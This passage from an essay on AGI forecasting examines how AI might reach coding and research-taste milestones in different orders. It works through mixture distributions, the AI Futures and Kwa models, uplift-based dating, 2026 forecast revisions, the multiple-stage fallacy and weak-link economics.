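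Both cases have the same first date and the same remaining work but end 1.2 years apart, so no single gap would be right for both. An average gap of 1.4 years would be too long if coding came first and too short if taste came first.

The example assumes that four years of work remain in either order, but teaching good taste to an AI that already codes reliably might take much longer than teaching reliable coding to an AI that already has good taste. If the coding work needed only 1.6 years, a twofold speed-up would cut it to 0.8 years and the order wouldn't matter. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate both the remaining work and the speed-up for each order.

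Feedback also restores much of the importance of the coding date. In this version of the table of nine dates, each date is when the skill would arrive without AI help, and the same speed-ups apply to whatever work is left once the first skill arrives. With coding in year 1 and taste due in year 4, the remaining three years of work take 0.6 years, so full automation comes at 1.6 instead of 4. The mean over all nine cases falls from 3.11 to 2.17. The mean is 1.4 when coding comes in year 1 and 2.2 when it comes in year 2, whereas without feedback it was the same for both years.

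The results depend heavily on the two speed-ups. The fivefold figure is Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess for a superhuman coder. They don't estimate a speed-up for an AI with excellent taste and poor code, but one can infer a rough figure from their survey of friends. Because companies already have a mix of good and average researchers, Kokotajlo and Lifland reduce the survey's overall factor of 6.25 to its square root, 2.5. The square root of the survey's 3.25 for choosing experiments is 1.8, so twofold is about right for an AI whose taste matches the company's best researchers.

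An AI with much better taste than any human could speed up research far more. Kokotajlo and Lifland discuss such an AI while answering the objection that work AI can't speed up will limit overall progress. Suppose implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't help with it. Choosing experiments instantly would then only double the number they run. But if AI also chose experiments that each produced five times the progress, taste would speed up research more than the superhuman coder does, and the taste-first order would be faster.

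Feedback also starts before either skill is complete, so a forecaster has to estimate how much AI helps along the way, and that estimate can move the dates by years. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the AI 2027 forecasts had, in significant part because it assumed less help from AI before that point.

### A tie as a separate possibility

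A forecaster who thinks two milestones might arrive together should model the gap between them as a mixture distribution, which combines separate cases and gives each a probability, rather than simply shortening the gap. In one case the gap is exactly zero, and in the others it could still last for years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland model the gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher as a mixture of this kind. The gap has a 15% chance of being zero and otherwise follows a lognormal distribution with an 80% interval from 1.5 to 10 years of human-only work. Half of the total probability must lie below the median. The zero case supplies 15 percentage points of that half, so the lognormal part must supply the other 35 out of its 85. The mixture's median is therefore the lognormal's 41st percentile (35/85), which is about 3.3 years.

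Suppose AI shows such good research taste that the forecaster raises the chance of a tie to 40% but keeps the shape of the distribution for the remaining cases. The lognormal part then has to supply only 10 of its 60 percentage points to reach 50%, so the median falls to about 1.9 years. The 90th percentile moves much less.

| Chance of a zero gap | Median gap | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.3 years | 9.3 years |
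| 40% | 1.9 years | 7.9 years |
| 50% | 0 | 7.2 years |

Raising the chance that the milestones arrive together from 15% to 40% cuts the median gap between them by more than 40%, but the 90th percentile by only 15%. At 50%, the median gap is zero, but there is still a one-in-ten chance that more than seven years of human-only work separate them. AI help would shorten these gaps. With the speed-ups in the takeoff forecast, going from 15% to 40% cuts the median from about four months to just over two, and the 90th percentile from about eleven months to nine and a half.

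A forecaster might instead drop the zero case and move the whole lognormal distribution earlier until its median is 1.9 years. Her 90th percentile would then be 4.9 years instead of 7.9. This treats evidence that the hard part might already be finished as if it also made every remaining obstacle easier, and it would leave her badly unprepared if the milestones did not arrive at the same time.

The result also depends on which cases lose probability to the tie. Kokotajlo and Lifland's three cases with a gap were cheap extra training (25%), expensive extra training (30%) and new science (30%). If the extra 25 points for the tie all come from the cheap-training case, the median falls from 3.2 to 2.6 years and the 90th percentile stays at 11.7. If they all come from the new-science case, the median falls to 1.6 years and the 90th percentile to 8.6. These figures combine the cases directly, so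 they differ slightly from those for the smooth curve. An AI with excellent taste would be a reason to doubt that research needs a completely new design, so some of the points should probably come from the new-science case.

The length of the tail is uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's table gives 10 years as the 90th percentile of the non-zero gap, but a later passage in the same forecast gives 20. With the 10-year figure, the standard deviation of this gap is about 85% of its mean, which isn't unusual for ordinary projects. In the project records that Trietsch and Baker drew on, the typical ratio was about 100%, and the lowest was 37%.

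### Stating uncertainty about the order

A forecaster can report all this without publishing a whole simulation. She should give a probability for each order, the dates she expects under each, and the dependence she has assumed. For the two skills in the first example, without feedback, that would look like this:

| Order | Probability | Mean date of full automation | Mean gap after coding |
|---|---|---|---|
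| Coding first | 67% | 3.33 | 1.67 years |
| Both in the same year | 22% | 2.5 | 0 |
| Taste first | 11% | 3 | 0 |

Weighting the three mean dates by their probabilities gives 3.11 again. But a reader needs the table as well as that figure to know what to do if taste arrives first. The mean gap of 1.11 years isn't a good estimate for any of the three orders.

The top row, where coding comes first, has the latest date for full automation because coding usually comes first when taste is slow, and slow taste delays full automation. Automating coding early doesn't delay anything in this example. A forecaster who believes that one order causes faster progress needs to state the speed-up she expects from each skill, because the conditional dates don't show whether the order causes the difference.

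The probability of each order also depends on how the two skills' arrival dates are assumed to be related. If both skills always arrived on their earliest, middle or latest dates together, coding would always come first, the gap would always be one year, and the mean date would be 3. If an early date for one always meant an equally late date for the other, perhaps because they compete for the same staff and computing power, taste would come first a third of the time and the mean date would be 3.33. The possible dates for each skill are the same in all these versions, so readers can't work out how likely a reversal is from separate ranges for coding and taste alone.

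The forecaster also shouldn't average the orders into a single date if they lead to very different ones. In the feedback example, full automation comes in year 2.8 if coding arrives first and year 4 if taste does. Suppose the chances of these orders are 70% and 30%. The mean is year 3.16, which doesn't match the date under either order. If each date has a standard deviation of 0.5 years, the overall standard deviation is 0.74 years, because uncertainty about the order adds to the uncertainty within each. Reporting 0.5 years would leave out the possibility that she has the order wrong.

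Kokotajlo and Lifland come closest to this format among the forecasts discussed so far. They make their later dates conditional on the superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, and they publish the 15% chance of a tie separately from the range for the other cases. A reader who thinks a tie is more likely can change that one number and recalculate. They don't give dates for a coder that arrives in 2030, or for an AI that acquires superb taste first, so a reader has to guess how the gaps would change.

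A forecaster should also show how far the date moves when she changes her least certain assumption, since that can matter more than the order. In a note on its own simpler model, METR points out that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Model can move the Automated Coder date from 2028 to 2049. To show the effect of dependence between milestones, she could publish the final interval twice, once assuming independent skills and once assuming a strong shared cause. If the two intervals are similar, readers needn't worry about the correlation, which nobody can measure. If they are far apart, she should report the wider one or explain why she believes the narrower.

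## Forecasts that track several skills or a continuous quantity

Forecasters can simulate how AI's abilities grow from month to month and look up when those abilities first meet each milestone's definition, instead of adding up the gaps between milestones. The AI Futures Project switched to this method in December 2025, and Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, published a much simpler version in February 2026. In such a simulation, research taste can mature before coding does. But both models make all of AI's abilities depend on a single quantity, which brings back much of the fixed order of milestones.

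### Coding and research taste on separate tracks

That quantity is effective compute, which Aschenbrenner also used. In the AI Futures Project's model, it determines the share of a company's coding that AI can do and how good AI's research taste is. Those two skills and the computing power available for experiments determine how quickly algorithms improve. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which improves both skills again.

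The forecaster has to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. In the December version, she guesses the time horizon AI would need to replace all of the company's coders, and the model extends METR's trend to find the effective compute that would produce that horizon. Before AI reaches that level, the share of coding tasks it can do rises along an S-shaped curve, so AI speeds up research well before it can do all of them.

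The model measures AI's research taste against that of the company's human researchers. The best researcher is about three standard deviations above the median and gets about 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste improves by a fixed number of standard deviations with every tenfold increase in effective compute. Once AI has better taste than some of the researchers, it takes over their share of the decisions, so its taste speeds up research even while people still write much of the code. The AI 2027 chain did not count any benefit from good taste before the superhuman coder arrived.

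A superhuman AI researcher must also qualify as an Automated Coder, so it arrives once both skills are ready and cannot come before the Automated Coder.

The length of the next stage depends partly on how good AI's taste is when it automates coding. Suppose AI's taste improves by two standard deviations with each tenfold increase in effective compute. If its taste is one standard deviation above the median researcher's when it automates coding, it needs roughly ten times more effective compute to match the best researcher. If it is one standard deviation below the median, it needs over a hundred times more. If it already matches the best researcher, both milestones arrive together. The length of the stage also depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, which may not be much if the company lacks the computing power to run more experiments.

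The taste track depends on the coding track, because the forecaster positions it by choosing how good AI's taste will be when it automates coding. If she learns that an Automated Coder needs ten times more effective compute than she thought, and doesn't change the taste setting, every level of taste also requires ten times more. The gap between the two milestones, measured in effective compute, stays the same, as it would if she had added a fixed gap to a later coding date. To represent an AI whose coding is late but whose taste is on time, she has to raise the taste setting.

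Within a single simulation, both skills rise with effective compute, so neither can stall while the other advances. No run would reproduce a case where a company trained its AI so heavily on coding that research taste stopped improving. The order of the two skills can differ between runs because each run draws its own settings, but the two tracks are correlated, so both tend to be fast or slow together.

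This also affects what happens after AI has automated all AI research. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Improvements in taste alone would produce an acceleration at least that strong in 17% of the new model's simulations, and in 35% of those where the superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure that early arrival should be followed by faster progress. If coding takes longer to automate, companies will own far more chips by then, and the later stages could be very quick.

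Under Kokotajlo's settings, AI makes coding ten times faster and has the research taste of a median researcher in May 2030. He judged that pairing plausible by intuition, but would have preferred to extrapolate measurements of how much AI speeds up coding.

By August 2026 there was some evidence about taste itself. Lifland and colleagues cite preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which found that Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts on research judgements with checkable answers. In response, Lifland raised his estimate of taste's rate of improvement by about a tenth. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, noted that the forecasters don't use taste to date the Automated Coder, but he thought the result was a reason to expect one sooner, assuming that good taste is a sign of general progress. The P-Zero result may not extend far beyond checkable questions, since the best model in Baig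 and colleagues' test did clearly worse than their estimate for human researchers.

### One curve for all research tasks

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Kwa's has eight. He doesn't separate coding from taste, because he thinks of early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding involves. He leaves out superhuman taste altogether. His model tracks f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

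f = σ(v × (ln E − ln H))

E is effective compute, H is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how quickly automation rises with effective compute. The function σ is the S-shaped function that Ho and colleagues used to predict benchmark scores.

People do only the tasks that AI can't. Kwa assumes that AI does its share of the tasks, f, so quickly that nobody has to wait for it. The speed-up in research labour is therefore 1/(1 − f). If f is 0.5, people can spend twice as much time on each remaining task.

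| Share of tasks automated (f) | Speed-up in research labour, 1/(1 − f) | Effect on research output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.5 |

The last column is much lower because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa raises the labour speed-up to a power of roughly 0.1 to 0.35, and the table uses 0.2. Growth in computing power adds to the resulting speed-up.

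Automating the last few tasks increases research labour far more than automating the same share earlier. Going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies research labour by ten, while going from 50% to 59% multiplies it by only 1.2. The last few tasks also take a long time to automate. On a middling value of v, AI needs about 12 times more effective compute to go from 50% of tasks to 73%. Kwa estimates that effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year in early 2026, with computing power growing 2.6-fold and algorithms improving fivefold. At that pace, AI would take just over two years to go from 50% to 90%, and slightly longer to go from 90% to 99%.

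Kwa's median date for 99% automation is late 2032 in the introduction of the METR note and mid-2032 in its results. He built the model in about fifteen hours and says he doesn't put much weight on the exact date. In his model, AI never automates the last task, so 99% is a substitute for milestones such as the Automated Coder. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, the curve for coding would level off at 105%, so it passes 100% at a definite point.

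A single logistic curve still puts tasks in a fixed order. Each task becomes automatable at some level of effective compute, and an AI that can do a hard task can do every easier one, so the tasks form a perfect Guttman scale with many steps. The coding tasks in the AI Futures Model also form such a scale, though coding and taste together do not.

Kwa's model also leaves out which tasks make up f. Suppose coding is half of AI research. One AI can do half the coding and half of everything else, and another can do all the coding and nothing else. Both have an f of 0.5 and make research labour twice as fast, so the model gives the same forecast for both. But if the methods that trained the second AI can't produce research taste, f will stay at 0.5, and the speed-up will never exceed two.

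For the system with superb taste and unreliable code, f leaves out the gain from choosing better experiments. If choosing experiments takes people a tenth of their time, automating that choice adds only 0.1 to f, however good the choices are, because f measures how much human work AI can replace, not how much better AI does it. Kwa accepts that superhuman taste could make progress faster than his model predicts, and he uses the model only to forecast when AI research becomes automated, not what happens next.

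### Yardsticks other than time horizon

Both groups wanted to depend less on time horizons. A single time horizon can hide large differences between skills, as Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* shows. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, AI's time horizon at 50% reliability appears to be about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, compared with an expected difference of about four times. On randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, the time horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's. The time horizons for these two kinds of task therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60, which is about two years of progress if time horizons double every four months.

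Naam attributes part of the gap between forecasts and workplace data to the benchmarks, because a computer must be able to mark the answers, which favours tidy tasks over the messy ones common at work.

In August, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to date the Automated Coder. They prefer coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes an AI company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the part above 1. If u is today's uplift, A is the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder, and d is the time in which the part above 1 doubles, then

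time remaining = d × log₂((A − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The part of the uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so these estimates put the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The main advantage of tracking uplift instead of time horizons is that the forecast depends less on the exact threshold. If the Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 instead of 20, the date moves by less than four months. In December, Kokotajlo wondered whether a time horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether AI would need a horizon of a hundred years. Those thresholds are about ten doublings apart, which would take almost three and a half years at four months per doubling.

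The starting uplift matters more, and the evidence about it conflicts. A METR experiment suggested an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic survey from April 2026, the average answer was 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, raising the starting uplift from 1.04 to 4 moves the forecast for an Automated Coder from spring 2030 to September 2027.

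The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic employees' estimates of their own uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues got 3.5 months after adjusting for Mythos Preview being above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months because other researchers he respects thought progress was slower.

Uplift reflects any skill AI lacks, because engineers save less time when they have to make up for it. But uplift doesn't show which skill is missing or how soon its absence will limit further gains. If AI can't do work that takes a tenth of engineers' time, uplift can't go above ten. Starting from 2, uplift could follow Kokotajlo's trend for fifteen months, reach 9, and then almost stop rising. Halstead similarly suggests that the Automated Coder may have to wait for AI that reasons soundly and reliably does what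 people want, and that uplift may grow more slowly if these qualities improve less quickly than technical skill.

The other addition is revenue. Lifland and colleagues find that the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. They extrapolate this trend and guess how much revenue a company would have when it builds an Automated Coder. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company uses to serve customers. It is a poor guide to missing research skills, because customers might pay a lot for AI that writes software and answers questions even if it has terrible research taste.

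Kokotajlo was struck that time horizon, uplift and revenue gave him almost the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the settings for all of them. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. All three methods also feed into the same model, so they share any mistake in how it projects effective compute.

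A list of research tasks makes missing skills easier to see. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations, proposes such a list. The list has over sixty tasks in six categories. The operations category, for instance, covers monitoring training runs, keeping large computer clusters working, and providing a reliable service to customers. Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 3, it does large parts of the work under close direction, and at 4 it does most of the work while a person supervises. At 5, it does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement.

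Epoch AI tried to split a task whenever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times, and used finer divisions for tasks that need research taste. A system that chose experiments well but wrote unreliable code would get an unusual set of ratings, and a forecaster could see from them which work people were still doing.

Averaging the ratings would lose that advantage. Suppose a list has sixty tasks. If AI gets a 5 on 57 of them and a 0 on the other three, its average is 4.75. People still have to do those three tasks themselves, and if the three take a tenth of their time, AI can't make the whole job more than ten times faster. AI would also average 4.75 if it got a 5 on 45 tasks and a 4 on the other 15, but then people would only have to supervise some of the work.

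The ratings are also subjective, and nobody knows which tasks AI must be able to do before research speeds up dramatically. For example, AIs doing research might not need to write memos for one another, so a low rating for memo writing might not matter. As Epoch AI points out, AI might also make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, and a list of today's tasks wouldn't include them.

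### How much one parameter can change

The AI Futures Model's doubling difficulty growth factor sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the one before. Changing this parameter can move the model's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and its influence was Kwa's main complaint about the model.

A small change in difficulty has such a large effect because it compounds. Going from a time horizon of half an hour to 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes twelve doublings. Suppose the first takes four months. If the rest take equally long, all twelve take four years. If each takes 10% less time than the previous one, they take 2.4 years, and even an infinite number would take only 40 months. If each takes 10% longer, the twelve take just over seven years. titotal's critique showed that we can't tell from past time horizons which pattern is right.

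The AI Futures Project prefers the version in which doublings get easier because it expects AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. AI's time horizon would then be infinite, which steady doubling would never produce. In December, Kokotajlo tested steady doubling with his other settings unchanged, and the forecast date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the faster pace seen since 2024, with a doubling about every four months, the date was 2030.

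Kwa's own results depend mainly on his assumptions about how quickly automation rises with effective compute and how much harder algorithms become to improve as they get more efficient. An unfavourable value for either one alone still gives a median before 2036. He therefore thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. That may be too confident. The models he has in mind share many assumptions, and he notes that he probably can't test his own on earlier data, because AI did little to automate research before 2025.

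Changing the structure of a model can matter as much as changing a parameter. The AI Futures Project compared its new model with the simpler of the two AI 2027 methods, using Lifland's median settings for both. The forecast for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it automates coding. Updated parameters, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments each added about a year. The forecasters say these improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence about AI did.

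A range from varying a model's parameters doesn't include the chance that the model itself is wrong. Lifland adjusted for possible mistakes and for a shortage of training data that the model leaves out, which moved his 90th percentile for the Automated Coder from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept his median but moved some probability to both earlier and later dates. He put the chance of events "going crazy" by the end of 2026 at about 9%, and the chance of no AGI by 2050 at about 6%.

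In August, Halstead lowered the model's chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. These corrections don't follow from a formula, but leaving them out would mean assuming that the model had no important mistakes.

### The revisions of 2026

The forecasters' dates for the Automated Coder became much earlier between December 2025 and August 2026.

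| Forecaster | Median in December 2025 | Median in August 2026 | 80% interval in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | November 2027 | January 2027 – April 2030 |
| Halstead | – | January 2029 | January 2027 – January 2050 |
| Lifland | Mid-2032 | January 2030 | June 2027 – October 2070 |

Much of this change came in the April update from Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which Lifland's median moved about as far as Kokotajlo's. The August forecasts assume that AI companies go as fast as technically possible. The earlier ones were unclear about whether they allowed for deliberate slowdowns, so the dates aren't perfectly comparable.

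METR's November report on Anthropic then caused a larger change. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, slightly below the 1.8 implied by METR's headline figures. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

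An acceleration of 1.7 times requires much more than a 1.7-fold increase in what each researcher gets done. In Kwa's model, with labour raised to the power of 0.2, research labour would have to become 14 times faster to increase output that much, which would require AI to automate 93% of research tasks. Even at a power of 0.35, AI would have to automate 78%. In January, Kwa estimated the share at 25–50%. The comparison is rough, but if METR is right, either automation has advanced very quickly or AI speeds up research in ways that Kwa's model leaves out, such as better taste.

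METR's estimate also casts doubt on the decision to lower the assumed amount by which AI speeds up research before it automates coding. In December 2025, that decision pushed the forecast date later by about two years. It was a reasonable correction to a model with known faults, but it may have gone too far.

In November, the forecasters concentrated on the superhuman AI researcher instead of the Automated Coder and used several methods to date it.

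| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in labour uplift that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
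| Keep only AI Futures Model simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Mowshowitz reports that Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Since a superhuman researcher must also be an Automated Coder, each forecast implies an Automated Coder by the same date.

The last method in the table shows both the strength and the weakness of a model that tracks several skills. Forecasters can discard the simulations that don't match new evidence and check the level of every skill in the rest. In a typical remaining simulation, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. But to get its result, METR measured the pace of progress rather than taste, using scores on well-specified tests, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). AI has good taste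 in the remaining simulations because taste is one of the few things in the model that could make progress so fast.

If something outside the model caused the acceleration, the remaining simulations will be misleading. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that more computing power for experiments probably contributed. The date also moved later when the forecasters kept only the simulations with an acceleration of 1.2 times in May, because those simulations usually had slower growth. The forecasters couldn't firmly establish why their August forecast had been so far off. So few simulations matched the evidence that relying heavily on February 2027 would be unwise.

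Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match or exceed top human experts at virtually all intellectual work before 2028. The AI Futures Model tracks coding and research taste separately but doesn't simulate skills in law, medicine or management. It estimates general ability from AI's research ability, a conversion the AI Futures Project calls very rough. Tadepalli objects that progress in other fields may depend on data that AI researchers can't produce on their own, and that METR's report contains no evidence about this. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore arrive in 2027 and still need years to learn other jobs.

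## Whether a broken order brings AGI nearer or holds it back

An AI with excellent research taste but unreliable code could make AGI look nearer or farther away. Each conclusion depends on premises that hold for only some milestones.

### The argument that AGI is nearer

The argument for an earlier date has three premises:

1. AGI needs only one working route, and a forecast with a single sequence of milestones leaves out all the others.
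2. If AI reaches a later milestone without an earlier one, the earlier one wasn't necessary.
3. A skill that arrives early speeds up research on the skills that are still missing.

In *Technology Forecasting*, the essayist Gwern argues that a technology succeeds if any approach to it works and fails only if every approach fails. Critics of the Wright brothers could have correctly said that their methods would never reproduce the flight of birds, but would have been wrong to conclude that people would never fly. Each method the Manhattan Project had for refining uranium or plutonium faced serious obstacles, so the project paid for several at once and needed only one to work.

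Forecasters can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough steps, multiplying their probabilities, and ignoring other routes to the same outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples was an article in which the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Trump won the nomination, although a 50% chance at each stage would give him less than a 2% chance of passing all six.

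In his blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky, who blamed three habits for making multi-stage probability estimates too low. When people estimate a later stage, they forget to assume that every earlier one succeeded. They overlook ways of reaching the goal without some of the stages. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a longer list of stages gives a lower overall probability.

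People who forecast AI through a sequence of milestones are most likely to go wrong by ignoring earlier successes when they estimate the chance of later ones. If AI automates coding, people who doubted that it could will have learned that AI is more capable than they thought, and they should raise their probability for the next milestone. Suppose the right probability for each of six milestones, given success in all the earlier ones, is 80%. The chance of reaching all six is then 26%. A forecaster who adjusts too little and gives each milestone 65% gets under 8%.

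Yudkowsky had also criticised Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps, and that he saw only one realistic route to revival, scanning the brain and simulating it. He gave physical revival less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic. He conceded that it's hard to imagine what you would believe after several surprises in a row. But he thought estimating in steps usually works well, since companies predict what share of people will become customers more accurately when they estimate each step than when they guess the overall figure. AGI forecasters, though, can't check their predictions against many cases as companies can.

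Gwern uses cryonics as an example of a process whose steps seem necessary but can be bypassed. People can die outside a hospital and still reach the freezer in time, and a cryonics company can go bankrupt without its patients thawing. He and Kaufman disagree about which steps have substitutes, and no rule about multiplying probabilities can settle that. Gwern accepts that some technologies depend on a single difficult step. Iterated embryo selection, a proposed way of selecting for traits over many generations in a laboratory, requires turning stem cells into eggs or sperm and back, and he thinks there is probably only one effective way to do it.

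Counting many routes to AGI can make a probability estimate too high, just as counting many stages can make it too low. Six independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 47% chance that at least one succeeds. If the right figure for each is 5%, the chance is only 26%. It is lower still if the routes share a cause of failure. If someone says there are many routes to AGI without listing them, nobody can check for these mistakes.

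Having several possible routes to a skill is a reason to expect it sooner, but it doesn't remove the skill from those the definition of AGI requires. For example, AI might learn to code from human programs, from practice with automatic tests, or by a method nobody has thought of yet, and only one of these has to work. But an AI that can't code can't do nearly all intellectual work, so it doesn't meet the definition, however its developers built it.

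A step skipped on the way to one milestone may still be necessary for AGI. If AI acquires superb taste before it can write reliable code, then automated coding wasn't necessary for taste, but it could be necessary for AGI. If a forecaster had allowed two years for automating coding before work on taste could begin, she can remove those two years from the path to taste, but she still has to allow time for whatever work on coding remains.

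### Greenblatt's update

Whether an early skill speeds up everything else is harder to assess, because the effect depends on how useful the skill is to researchers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had to make this judgment in early 2026, when AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas turned out to be far longer than he had expected. He raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

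His new figure is 30% if automation means that a company would do better to fire everyone working on AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020. It is perhaps 26% if automation means that firing them would slow the work by only about 5%.

AI is so good at these software tasks because it can write tests for its own program and revise the program until it passes. A bad decision slows the project but seldom ruins it. Greenblatt gave AI two projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years, and it seemed to complete 3 to 12 months' worth of work. He also asked it to improve something in AI research that was already well optimised, which required finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. It made between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress.

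Greenblatt gives four reasons why success on these software tasks makes him expect automated research sooner. Each depends on a different assumption about the rest of the work.

| Greenblatt's reason | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| AI did something he thought it couldn't do yet, so it is probably more capable in general | Skill at these tasks reflects a more general ability |
| Each doubling of the time horizon on these tasks seems easier than the last | The same will happen on tasks that are harder to check |
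| AI that is extremely good at these tasks could speed up AI research | Enough of AI research consists of such tasks |
| Better prompts and supporting software would get much more out of existing models | They would also help with the rest of a researcher's job |

The speed-up of research is the only effect that fits the premise that an early skill helps with the others, and Greenblatt is unsure how large it will be. Most AI research needs expensive experiments or good judgement, though some tasks don't, such as building internal tools and writing faster code for an exactly specified experiment. He therefore expects AI that excels only at these tasks to speed up research moderately, until companies run into some other limit. But he thinks research would still accelerate enormously, perhaps through huge numbers of small experiments, if AI could do easily checked software tasks a trillion times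 faster and more cheaply than people, even if it was no better than today at anything else.

He also shortened his timeline for reasons unrelated to the order of skills. New models from Anthropic and OpenAI beat his expectations twice in a row, and he expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026. He doesn't say how much each reason contributed to the doubling of his probability, so the doubling shouldn't be used as an estimate of the effect of a broken order.

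Over the same period, Greenblatt also saw evidence for a later date. AI's taste and judgement were poor in many fields and improving much more slowly than its ability to work as an agent. He suspects that taste comes mostly from pretraining, when a model learns from a vast amount of text, unless developers train the model specifically for the field. He guesses that pretraining advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. At that pace, AI seemed at least several years from using expensive experiments as well as the best researchers do.

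However, he thinks much of today's progress comes from fairly unexciting research, so AI that resembled very fast engineers with mediocre taste could still speed up progress a lot. If METR's November estimate for Anthropic is right, it supports this, because the company doubled its pace while AI still did worse than experts on the broader tests of taste.

Greenblatt's dates also show why an early milestone should shorten the gap after it. He forecasts when a company would rather fire its researchers than give up its AI, and when AI will outperform top experts at almost all intellectual work. His median dates for these two milestones are about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between them is only about 1.75 years if the first happens before 2035. The median dates are further apart because, as in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, any step could take a very long time. If the first milestone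 arrives in mid-2028, he expects an even shorter gap, since whatever made it come early would probably help with the second.

### The argument that AGI is farther away

The argument for a later date also has three premises:

1. AGI requires every skill on some list.
2. More of one skill can't make up for the lack of another.
3. A skill that is late now will stay late.

AGI requires a list of skills largely by definition. The length of the list depends on the definition, and one that covers "nearly all" intellectual work allows a few gaps. An AI would still count as AGI if it couldn't judge perfumes, but it would have to be able to write reliable software.

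Economists study whether one skill can make up for another under the name of weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe an economy whose total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of each task:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes every task essential. Even if all tasks but one had infinite output, total output would be no more than the output of that one task.

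The table applies the formula to a research project with two tasks, coding and choosing experiments, that start with equal output.

| σ | Total output if coding increases tenfold | Total output if coding becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 times | 1.26 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | No limit |

If σ is low, further gains in coding add almost nothing beyond a certain point, but if σ is above 1, enough coding can replace good judgement entirely. Greenblatt's experience suggests some substitution is possible, since he often made up for AI's poor taste by having it do a project far more thoroughly than necessary. That works when each extra attempt takes few resources, but it would be impractical if each one were a large training run.

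Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if US private businesses had used machines only for the tasks machines already did in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between then and 2023. Most of the growth came from giving machines new tasks, even though machines also got much better at the old ones. By analogy, teaching AI a missing skill should do more for research than making a fast AI coder faster. The 87% figure is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate which tasks businesses had automated each year, a step they call "heroic". They also label the paper preliminary.

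In the model, if AI continues the historical pattern, the economy grows only 2.5% a year in 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite in about 2060. Even then, this doesn't happen until machines can do every essential task.

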